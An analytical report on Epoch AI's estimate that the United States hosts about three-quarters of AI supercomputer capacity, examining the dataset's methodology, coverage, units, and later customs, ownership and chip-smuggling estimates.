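# Epoch AI's estimate that the United States holds three-quarters of AI supercomputer capacity

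## What the figure measures and how it was calculated

In April 2025 Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim published *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a study of about 500 supercomputers that companies, governments and universities use to develop and run AI systems. They found that, as of March 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset and China about 15%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, keeps the dataset online.

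The 75% is a share of performance, so one very large machine can outweigh dozens of small ones. The denominator is the total performance of the systems in the dataset, which covers an estimated 10–20% of existing AI supercomputer performance. Epoch AI counts each system towards the country where it is physically located and records its owner separately. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes the United States as "owning" 75% of performance in its abstract for a 2025 workshop on AI governance, but the calculation sorts machines by location.

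Much of the interest in the figure comes from American export controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes these as restricting China from importing advanced AI chips, buying the equipment to make them and using leading chip manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC.

### Chips, operations and number formats

AI chips are processors that do the same simple arithmetic on large blocks of numbers at once. Training or using a neural network consists mostly of multiplying such blocks together. Nvidia makes most of these chips and calls them GPUs (graphics processing units, after their original use). Google makes its own, called TPUs.

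The usual unit of speed is the FLOP/s, one arithmetic operation per second. Epoch AI generally calculates a system's speed by multiplying its number of chips by the peak speed of each chip. For example, Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs in Memphis, had 200,000 chips in March 2025, a mix of Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200. Each chip peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the whole system peaks at about 1.98 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

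The figure is based on chips' peak arithmetic speed, and real work stays well below that peak. Elsewhere, the paper assumes that large training runs achieve 40% of it. The shortfall probably differs between countries, which would skew the comparison. The paper warns that Chinese chips may fall further short of their peak because their software is less mature than Nvidia's, which would make the Chinese share look too large. Peak arithmetic speed is also a poor guide to how fast a chip serves a finished model to users, since that depends heavily on how quickly the chip can move data in and out of memory. Nvidia's H20, designed for sale in China, has about a seventh of the H100's peak speed but matches it on some of this work. For serving models, the measure therefore makes China look weaker than it is.

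Peak speed also depends on the format of the numbers. A chip can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Numbers with fewer bits are less exact, but they take up less memory and the chip processes them faster. The H100 does about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones. AI developers trained models mainly in 32 bits until the late 2010s, then moved to 16, and by 2025 were moving to 8. The paper's country shares are all based on 16-bit performance.

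Numbers like 10²⁰ mean little to most readers, so Epoch AI also converts performance into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s needed to match it. This conversion considerably changes the comparison with China.

### What counts as an AI supercomputer

To enter the dataset, a system had to contain chips that can speed up AI work, stand on a single data-centre campus, and have at least 1% of the performance of the largest known system when it opened. The threshold was relative because developers of leading models usually need more compute than their predecessors used, so a fixed one would have admitted more and more systems irrelevant to them. It was below 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024 and reached 2,000 by March 2025, so a cluster of 1,500 H100s that qualified in early 2024 would not have qualified if it had opened a year later. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) now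 fixes the threshold at 1,000 H100s for all systems that open after 2024.

The campus rule was a compromise. A single-building rule would have been easier to define, but some systems span several well-connected buildings on one site. A fixed radius of two or five miles would have required exact locations, which Epoch AI lacked for most systems. In principle, the best definition would count any set of chips that can train a large model as one AI supercomputer, however far apart they are. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained models across several campuses. But applying that definition requires details of the network between the chips, which owners almost never publish. Epoch AI also did not require proof of good networking within a campus, reasoning that an owner could add it later for perhaps 10–20% of the system's cost.

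One judgement call was whether to include China's Sunway OceanLight. Its processors mainly do the job of ordinary CPUs, and Epoch AI was unsure whether to call them AI chips. Epoch AI included it because the processors handle 16-bit numbers and the machine ranked among the ten fastest of its time.

### How the authors found the systems

Epoch AI had no ready-made public list of AI supercomputers to work from. The closest was the Top500, which has ranked supercomputers since 1993 by how fast they solve systems of linear equations. Entry is voluntary, and cloud companies have little reason to submit their systems. The test also uses 64-bit numbers, which AI work doesn't need, and Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022. Several market-research firms sell databases but don't usually disclose how they compile them.

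The authors searched the web for AI supercomputers. They split January 2019 to March 2025 into 12-day windows and ran automated Google searches for each window, using phrases such as "AI supercomputer", "GPU cluster" and "H100 cluster" and keeping the top 10 to 30 results per phrase. They also searched country by country for each year. These searches returned over 20,000 websites. A script passed the text of each one to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, with instructions to list every AI supercomputer mentioned and the number and type of its chips. Merging duplicates left about 2,500 candidates. The authors used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find more sources on each, then checked the candidates by hand and entered those that met the definition. More than 500 of the most important entries, including most of the Chinese ones, got a second check.

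Epoch AI filled some of the gaps using the Top500 list, results from the MLPerf industry benchmark, marketplaces that rent out GPUs, and reports of individual training runs. The Top500 often gives the number of processor cores in a machine's accelerators but not the number of chips, so Epoch AI divided the core count by the number of cores per chip, after testing this method on machines whose chip counts it already knew.

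Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in mainland China and Hong Kong. Epoch AI has withheld their method because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports later lost the relevant information or became sources of malware. The public data omits the names of Chinese systems and rounds their values to one significant figure, so an entry of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s can stand for anything from 1.5 to 2.5 × 10¹⁹. Some researchers may get the full records on request. China's share is the one people argue about most, but outsiders can check the Chinese total only roughly and cannot trace a Chinese entry back to its source.

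### From 825 entries to 470

The full dataset had 825 entries, many of them plans, rumours or second reports of the same machine. The authors removed 355 before calculating anything:

| Reason for removal | Entries removed | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the definition (85 too small, 14 for other reasons) | 99 | 726 |
| Possible duplicate of another entry | 92 | 634 |
| Not clearly on a single campus | 36 | 598 |
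| Existence less than "likely" | 15 | 583 |
| Planned, not yet running in March 2025 | 113 | 470 |

Removing plans and duplicates is hard to object to, but the campus rule is less neutral. It affects China's 15% share more than the American 75%, because Chinese computing zones sometimes announce one total for several sites. Epoch AI's published entries include three confirmed and operating Chinese systems, all from 2024, that are marked "No" in the field for a single cluster. Their 16-bit performance is about 5, 4 and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁰, which is more than half of everything the paper counts for China. The rule also excludes some American capacity, such as 32,000 Nvidia chips at the cloud company Lambda Labs, but those come to only 3 or 4% of the American total. Including the three Chinese systems would not necessarily make China's share half as large again, because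 some of the Chinese totals may cover sites that the dataset also lists individually, and those chips would then be counted twice.

Epoch AI also avoids double counting when an owner expands a system. It gives the new phase its own entry and removes the old one on the day the new phase opens. In February 2025, for example, the second phase of Colossus, with 200,000 chips, replaced the first, with 100,000.

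### The sum

In March 2025, the American systems added up to 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, the Chinese systems to 1.9 × 10²⁰, and those of the European Union to 5.6 × 10¹⁹. (Colossus alone, at 1.98 × 10²⁰, slightly exceeds the Chinese total.) The United States has 79% of the combined capacity of these three, which is 1.16 × 10²¹. Its 75% share is of the worldwide total, which must therefore be about 1.21 × 10²¹. The European Union has just under 5% of that total and China just under 16%, which is consistent with the reported "around 15%" for China.

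Epoch AI repeated the calculation in May 2025 with the 417 clusters for which it had a country, an opening date and a 16-bit performance figure. It found shares of 74.5% for the United States, 14.1% for China, 4.8% for the European Union, 1.8% for Norway, 1.4% for Japan and 3.5% for all other countries.

### Why the ratio depends on the unit

The same systems give quite different ratios between the two countries in the paper's two units.

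| Unit | United States | China | European Union | US total ÷ Chinese total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.8 |
| H100-equivalents | 850,000 | 110,000 | 50,000 | 7.7 |

Epoch AI converts each system's performance to H100-equivalents by taking its performance in the lowest precision its chips support, out of 32, 16 and 8 bits, and dividing by the H100's 8-bit rate. The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a system that is no faster at 8 bits, or for which Epoch AI has only a 16-bit figure, counts for half as much as it would in a 16-bit comparison. For example, Frontier, an American government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at both precisions and counts as 7,283 H100-equivalents in the dataset. It counts as 14,566 in the paper's table of record-holding machines, which divides each machine's 16-bit performance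 by the H100's 16-bit rate.

For most of the large Chinese entries, as for Frontier, the public data give only a 16-bit figure. The totals support this, since one American H100-equivalent corresponds to 1.07 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, close to what a real H100 delivers, while one Chinese H100-equivalent corresponds to 1.7 × 10¹⁵.

It is hard to tell how much of this reflects the hardware. A missing 8-bit figure may mean that the chips run no faster at 8 bits, or only that the owner announced a single performance figure. Epoch AI reports that Chinese announcements often leave out the type of chip and the precision. If every Chinese system in the dataset doubled its speed at 8 bits, as the H100 does, China would have about 190,000 H100-equivalents and the ratio would fall to 4.4. But if a Chinese owner quoted an 8-bit rate without saying so and the dataset lists it as 16-bit, China's share of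 16-bit performance is too high.

The 16-bit ratio rests on better data than the 8-bit ratio. Epoch AI has a 16-bit figure for 92% of its records and an 8-bit figure for 49%, and advises readers to treat H100-equivalents as giving a "sense" of scale, not a precise measurement. The authors also preferred 16 bits because 8-bit rates make systems from the early 2020s, when few developers trained in 8 bits, look more powerful than they were in use.

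Neither ratio matches the paper's text, which puts American performance at "almost 9 times" China's and 17 times the European Union's. The 17 is exactly 850,000 divided by 50,000, so the sentence evidently compares H100-equivalents. On that basis, however, the ratio for China should be 7.7, and rounding cannot explain the difference. Dividing China's 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s directly by the H100's 8-bit rate gives about 96,000 H100-equivalents and a ratio of 8.9, which may be the source of "almost 9", though the paper does not show the calculation.

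## How much a 10–20% sample can support

A dataset with only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance can still give accurate country shares, provided it covers about the same fraction of each country's performance. If it included 15% of American performance, 15% of Chinese and 15% of everyone else's, every total would be too low by the same factor and the shares would be right. If coverage differs between countries, the shares can be corrected by dividing each country's total by its coverage before calculating them. The 75% estimate therefore depends much more on how American coverage compares with Chinese coverage than on how high either is.

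The US share of the dataset may differ from the US share of total AI supercomputer capacity because the sample isn't random. Epoch AI could only use what owners had chosen to publish. Companies that sell computing time have a reason to advertise their clusters, while companies that build for their own use often don't disclose theirs. To see how much it had missed, Epoch AI compared the dataset with four sets of outside figures.

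### Coverage by chip and by company

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* first compares its sample with public estimates of how many chips of each type manufacturers had made by the end of 2024. The A100 is the H100's predecessor, the MI300 comes from Nvidia's American rival AMD, and the last three models in the table are versions that Nvidia designed for sale in China.

| Chip | Estimated production | In the dataset | Coverage given in the paper |
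|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 20–37% |
| A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 4% |
| H20 | 1 million | 0 | 0% |
| H800 and A800 | over 200,000 | 2,000 | under 1.5% |
| All of these | 9.6–13.1 million | 1.2 million | 9–13% |

Some of the percentages are slightly off. Dividing the H100 counts gives 18–33%. The paper's summary puts coverage of the three China-only models at about 2%, but the counts in the table give 0.2%. The authors knew of another 30,000 H20s, probably belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, but left them out because they could not tell whether the chips were all in one place.

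The overall figure of about 10% counts every chip equally. An H100 has more than three times the 16-bit performance of an A100 or a Google TPU v4, and it is also the chip the dataset covers best. Coverage is therefore probably higher than 10% when measured by performance.

The missing TPUs make the American share too low, since Google is an American company and probably keeps most of them in the United States. The missing H20s, H800s and A800s make the Chinese share too low, as do smuggled chips, which may have exceeded 100,000 in a single year, according to the paper. A rough calculation suggests that the missing TPUs and the missing H20s, H800s and A800s nearly cancel out in their effect on the ratio of American to Chinese performance. If the missing TPUs are about as fast as the TPU v4, they add up to a little over 10²¹ FLOP/s. A million H20s, at a seventh of the H100's speed, add up to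 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and 200,000 H800s and A800s to at most 2 × 10²⁰. The missing American performance is therefore at least three times the missing Chinese performance, compared with a ratio of 4.8 in the dataset. The dataset also has very few of the chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, but nobody has published a trustworthy count of those.

The second comparison is with reports of how many chips individual companies owned at the end of 2024. The figures are for H100s, except those for the two Chinese companies, which are for "Hoppers", the Nvidia generation that includes both the H100 and the much slower H20.

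| Company | Reported chips | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| CoreWeave | 175,000 | 57,000 | 33% |
| Google | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| Amazon (AWS) | 200,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Tencent | 230,000 | 0 | 0% |

The paper lists the cloud company CoreWeave at 23%, which is 57,000 chips divided by 250,000 instead of 175,000. Its summary also lists Amazon at 10%, probably referring to a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced in 2023. The table omits that cluster because it may span several campuses.

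When the rows are added up by nationality, the dataset has 17–21% of the chips reported for the six American companies but 1.5% of those reported for ByteDance and Tencent. If that difference held for the two countries as a whole, the 75% estimate would be worthless. But the comparison almost certainly exaggerates the problem, because the table can only count systems whose chips the authors could identify. Many Chinese systems are in the dataset with a performance figure but no chip type, so they add to China's 15% without appearing in any company's row. The authors also found two Tencent systems but could not determine the chips or performance of either. The company figures are unverified, and some of the sources contradict each other.

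### The Chinese total

The third comparison avoids this difficulty because it uses total 16-bit performance, regardless of chip type. The market-research firm IDC publishes a yearly estimate for China.

| Year | Chinese systems in the dataset (FLOP/s) | IDC's total for China (FLOP/s) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.05 × 10¹⁹ | 7.50 × 10¹⁹ | 14% |
| 2021 | 1.88 × 10¹⁹ | 1.55 × 10²⁰ | 12% |
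| 2022 | 3.46 × 10¹⁹ | 2.60 × 10²⁰ | 13% |
| 2023 | 4.18 × 10¹⁹ | 4.17 × 10²⁰ | 10% |
| 2024 | 1.46 × 10²⁰ | 7.25 × 10²⁰ | 20% |

The main reason to trust the country shares is a comparison with a total for China. It puts Chinese coverage between 10% and 20% in every year, the same range Epoch AI estimates for the world. Epoch AI looked for similar totals for other countries and found none it considered reliable, so American coverage has to be inferred from the chip and company figures.

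IDC's total includes computing centres too small for the dataset, so coverage of Chinese systems that meet the definition is probably somewhat higher than the table shows. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study by the Chinese state research institute CAICT, describes small and medium-sized centres in the range of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, equivalent to a few hundred H100s and well below the dataset's threshold. The Chinese reporter 谷 notes that IDC published the 2024 figure jointly with Inspur, which makes AI servers and has a commercial interest in the market.

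Official figures suggest IDC's total could be too low. IDC expected China to reach 1.04 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2025. China's National Data Administration later reported 1.59 × 10²¹ at 16 bits for the end of that year, according to 高 (2026), *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*. Either China built much faster than IDC expected or the government counts more than IDC does. If the difference in counting explains the whole gap, and the same was true a year earlier, coverage in 2024 was about 13%, not 20%.

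IDC's total can also be used to check the 15% estimate for China, which the paper does not do. If the dataset's 1.21 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, the world total is between 6 × 10²¹ and 1.2 × 10²². IDC's figure for China would be 6–12% of that, or 9–18% if raised by half to match the official count. The dates differ by a couple of months and the world total is very uncertain, but on these numbers 15% looks more like a high estimate than a low one.

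### The largest training runs

For the fourth comparison, the authors took the 25 AI models with the largest known training runs and looked for the machine that trained each one. They found a confirmed or plausible match for 12. In three of these matches, the only evidence for the machine was the report on the model itself, and another three were unconfirmed. None of the three Anthropic Claude models on the list had a match.

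Nine of the 25 runs on the world list had a confirmed match, as did eight of the 25 largest Chinese runs, so there is little sign that the authors did better in one place than the other. Including unconfirmed matches makes the Chinese list look better by raising its total to 16, but six of the eight added matches were versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

This is the weakest of the four checks. Machines that train famous models get more publicity than those that serve users, so finding half of the training machines doesn't mean finding half of all capacity. The check also depends on developers disclosing their hardware, and many don't. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no hardware information for at least 40% of top models.

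### How far unequal coverage could move the shares

The paper gives no error range for the 75%. The figures below are this report's own calculations. They start from 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else, and assume that coverage differs between these groups as much as the paper's 10–20% range allows.

| Coverage: US / China / elsewhere | True US share | True Chinese share |
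|---|---|---|
| 15% / 15% / 15% | 75% | 15% |
| 20% / 10% / 15% | 63% | 25% |
| 10% / 20% / 15% | 84% | 8% |

In the second row, for example, 75 divided by 0.20 is 375, 15 divided by 0.10 is 150, and 10 divided by 0.15 is 67. The US figure of 375 is 63% of the sum.

The sample supports "well over half" much better than it supports "75%". For the American share to fall below half, coverage of the United States would have to be more than four times coverage of China, assuming other countries were covered as well as the United States. Only the company figures show a gap that large, and they leave out much of the Chinese data. China's share is proportionally far less certain, since it could be about three times as high with a gap that large as with equal coverage.

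### Single machines and the 2022 peak

Epoch AI warns that adding one system can noticeably change the distribution. Colossus is the clearest example because it supplies more than a fifth of the American total. Without it, the American share would be about 70% and the Chinese share about 19%. xAI publicised Colossus heavily, but if a Chinese company had secretly built a machine of the same size, adding it to the dataset would raise China's share to about 28%.

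Single machines mattered even more in earlier years, when the totals were much smaller. In the dataset, the United States held about 70% of capacity and China about 20% at the start of 2019. China's share rose to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to 15% by March 2025. The authors say they are unsure whether the rise was real or came from their low coverage, so these figures don't establish that American export controls stopped a Chinese surge.

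There are good reasons for that doubt. China's total at the end of 2021 was only 1.88 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, less than a tenth of Colossus. Nearly a third of it came from Sunway OceanLight, whose processors the authors hesitated to call AI chips. Without that machine, China's peak share would have been about 31%. The comparison with IDC shows coverage of China slipping from 14% to 12% during 2021, so unusually good coverage can't explain the rest. If the peak is an artefact, it is more likely because the authors missed American systems, but they have no yearly American total to test that against.

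The fall in China's share after 2022 is also hard to interpret. During 2024, Chinese performance in the dataset grew 3.5-fold, while IDC's total grew by 74%, so much of the apparent growth came from the dataset covering a larger fraction of what existed. If coverage had stayed at 10%, China's share in March 2025 would have been roughly 8 or 9%.

### Chinese secrecy

Chinese owners have had reasons to say less about their supercomputers. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, American sanctions often followed announcements of new Chinese systems. Out of concern about military use, the US government put the computer maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centres on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. The export controls on AI chips in October 2022, and the tighter versions of 2023 and 2024, gave owners another reason to stay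 quiet, especially those running smuggled chips. Epoch AI also cites reports that attention from American think tanks had made China less open.

Epoch AI accepts that secrecy probably increased but argues that this did not reduce its coverage. It added fewer Chinese systems for 2021 and 2022, but the number rose again in 2024, and its coverage never fell below 10% of IDC's total.

The comparison with IDC addresses the concern about systems that IDC could see and Epoch AI could not, but it doesn't help with systems hidden from both. A data centre full of smuggled H100s that neither knew about would be missing from both sides of the comparison, so the coverage figure would be unaffected. The 15% is therefore safest as an estimate for the Chinese computing that owners are willing to discuss, or at least don't actively hide.

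### Peak speed and useful work

Even with complete coverage, the shares would still compare theoretical peaks, and Chinese chips may fall further short of their peaks because their software is weaker. AMD's MI300X has a higher peak than the H100, but the research firm SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large-scale training for the same reason. The effect on China's share is hard to estimate because the authors don't know which chips most of the Chinese systems contain. If Chinese systems did half as much useful work as American ones for the same peak speed, China's share of useful performance would be around 8 or 9%.

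Some Chinese capacity is also partly idle. CAICT reports that use of AI computing centres varies widely and singles out those built by local governments and state-owned investors. These centres count in full towards China's total, whether or not anyone uses them.

The American total should also be adjusted downward, because almost 5% of it comes from El Capitan, a government machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that does scientific research. Epoch AI later renamed the dataset "GPU clusters", noting that many of the machines do work unrelated to AI and that some lack the networking for the most demanding AI jobs. It has since marked the dataset as deprecated and directs readers to a newer database of data centres.

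The dataset is missing a million H20s. Counted by 16-bit peak speed, they would add only about 140,000 H100-equivalents, but this measure understates their capacity for running finished models. On workloads where an H20 is as fast as an H100, they would do the work of a million H100s.

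## Where chips stand, who owns them and who uses them

The 75% estimate counts chips by location, which is only one way to assign compute to countries. If a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia from an American cloud company, the chips count as Malaysian by location (hosted compute), American by ownership (owned compute) and Chinese by use (used compute).

Such rentals are common enough to worry American officials. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that an American agency was mapping how Chinese AI firms legally rent Nvidia chips overseas. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, note that Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Such a site adds to the compute hosted in the United States even though a Chinese company owns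 and uses it.

### Following chips through customs

In October 2026, Epoch AI published the AI Chip Imports explorer, which estimates hosted compute from worldwide customs records and data on domestic chip production, so it doesn't depend on owners announcing their machines. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

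Customs records can be used for this because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so a chip bound for any other country has to cross a border. The explorer also needs production data because chips that China makes for itself never cross one.

Customs records list a shipment's value, often the number of units, and a broad category of goods that covers both AI servers and ordinary ones, but not how much compute the shipment contains. The price per unit helps distinguish the two kinds of server. Nanos and colleagues calculate a price of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit for certain server shipments from Indonesia and Malaysia, and only AI servers cost that much.

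The next step is to convert dollars into compute, which depends on the mix of chips. In one smuggling case that Epoch AI has analysed, half of the chips were Nvidia's newer B200s, and $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. In another case, the chips were all H100s and cost $25,000 each. An analyst who assumed the wrong mix could therefore be off by 40%.

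Destinations are also hard to trace. Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records the country where the goods were made. If a Taiwanese server goes to China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. Partly for this reason, the value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China.

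The explorer could still count chips in the American total after they have left the country. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of restricted chips reaching China. The effect is probably modest, since Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggling to China is about 3% of the world's compute. If all those chips had gone through the United States and were still counted there, correcting the error would lower the American share from 72% to 69% and raise China's from 10% to 13%.

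### Is this the same result as in 2025?

The explorer's estimate of the American share is close to the 2025 paper's 75%, although the two methods have little in common. This agreement is the best evidence so far that gaps in the 2025 sample did not badly distort the American share.

China's share fell from 15% to 10%, but the drop may reflect a difference in units more than a change in China. The paper's shares are based on 16-bit performance, while Epoch AI's 2026 estimates of ownership and smuggling use H100-equivalents. If the imports explorer also uses H100-equivalents, its American-to-Chinese ratio of 7.2 should be compared with the paper's ratio in that unit, which was 7.7.

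China's share in the original database also fell by more than three percentage points as the database grew by only 65 clusters. In May 2025, with 417 clusters, Epoch AI found 74.5% of 16-bit performance in the United States and 14.1% in China. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* used 482 clusters from a later version and found 77.6% in the United States and 10.8% in China.

That database is now deprecated. A chart the Federal Reserve (2026) made from Epoch AI's data runs only to July 2025, and the Federal Reserve treats the chart's Chinese values as lower bounds.

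### Stock and new additions

The 72% is a cumulative total, so it changes slowly when countries' purchases change. The Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which covers the explorer, puts the American share of compute added in the first half of 2026 at 78%. It also reports that China has about 18% of AI chips by number.

Epoch AI's own summary of the explorer gives the 72% and the 10% but not the 78% or the 18%. The news report also wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington and wrongly dates the 75% estimate to the end of 2025. The 78% and the 18% are plausible, but they deserve less weight than the 72% and the 10%.

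A US share of 78% in the first half of 2026 is at least compatible with a share of 72% overall. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. At that rate, the first half of 2026 accounts for over a third of all the computing power sold up to that point. For both shares to be right, the United States must have taken about 68% of what was sold before 2026. If it went on taking 78%, its share of the total would reach 75% by the spring of 2027.

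Counting chips instead of computing power raises China's share from 10% to 18%, which implies that the average AI chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes this to export controls and to China's reliance on less powerful chips.

### Who owns the chips

In April 2026, Epoch AI released the AI Chip Owners explorer, which estimates how much compute different owners hold. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI starts from estimates of how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have produced for sale or for their own use. It then divides the chips among owners using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own research on the largest data centres.

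At the end of 2025, five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading hyperscalers, and their share had been falling.

This 71% does not confirm the 72% above, because the two figures measure different things. The 71% includes chips the hyperscalers keep abroad and leaves out every other American owner. xAI had roughly another 3% of the world's compute, and cloud companies such as CoreWeave add more. American owners therefore hold more than 71% of the world's compute.

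This method gives a very different result for Google than the search for announced supercomputers. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of those were its own TPUs (Epoch AI's range is 3.1 to 4.5 million). The 2025 dataset contained 95,000 TPUs and only 850,000 H100-equivalents for the whole United States. The figures are nine months apart, but they differ mainly because Google rarely announces its clusters.

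For China, Epoch AI adds up the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought. The count uses the chips' rated speed, which may overstate the contribution of Huawei, by then the largest source of AI compute in China. It leaves out smuggled chips and any computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Adding the smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled compute equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China.

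Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, once from where chips leave the legal supply chain and once from the buyers they reach. For the supply-side estimate, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appears to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it imported.

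Epoch AI discounted these cases because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. This second adjustment matters most, and there is little evidence for it. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. The supply-side estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

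On the buyers' side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year. It used a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and assumed that most sell between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The resulting estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

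The final range is narrower than the range from either simulation because Epoch AI averaged the two. The narrower range makes sense if their errors are mostly independent. But some of the same cases appear in both, so the true uncertainty is probably a bit wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Two other estimates are similar but add little independent support. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their figure to 2025, for a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's buyer-side estimate also uses parts of the same model.

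Trade data provide a more independent check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $18,000 each, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling routes.

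We can estimate how smuggling changes China's share from Epoch AI's percentages. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3% of the world's compute, the world had about 22 million. Epoch AI also says that 300,000 would be a quarter of what China bought legally or made, so China had about 1.2 million from those sources. The smuggled chips don't add to the world total because they are already in the sales figures under another owner.

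| Smuggled compute (H100-equivalents) | China's total | Smuggled part of it | China's share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 0% | 5.5% |
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% | 7% |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% | 8.5% |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% | 13% |

The median brings China's share close to the 10% in the imports explorer. Smuggling may well explain much of the difference between the two explorers, since at least some smuggled chips appear in Chinese customs records. Importing these chips breaks American rules, but selling them is legal in China. Even at the top of the range, China would have less than a fifth of what the five hyperscalers own.

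In December 2026, Nanos and colleagues reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Comparing this with Epoch AI's estimate requires converting electrical power into computing capacity. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million H100s. The figure in H100-equivalents would be higher if many of the chips were newer, because newer chips do more work per watt.

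That is well above 660,000, but it includes most of another year. Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026 alone. At $18,000 per H100-equivalent, that would be about 600,000 H100-equivalents if the trade was all AI chips and they all reached China. Adding Epoch AI's median gives almost 1.3 million, so the two sources roughly agree. The world's compute probably more than doubled in 2026, so smuggled chips would still be only 2 or 3% of the total.

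### Who runs work on them

The compute AI companies use is more relevant to judging what they can do than where the chips are or who owns them, but it is also the hardest of the three to count. Ownership data can't substitute for usage data. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) states that it tracks only ownership and that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon.

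Those rentals leave the American share unchanged, because an American company is on both sides of the contract. Chinese rentals abroad do change the comparison. When Epoch AI published its smuggling estimate in April 2026, American rules generally permitted them, subject to checks on the customer and the purpose. (The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November, as *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports.)

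*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* roughly estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents are available to rent. It starts with the about 20 million sold between 2022 and 2025. It then subtracts the chips sold to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which leaves about 16 million, and finally those that American AI developers have reserved.

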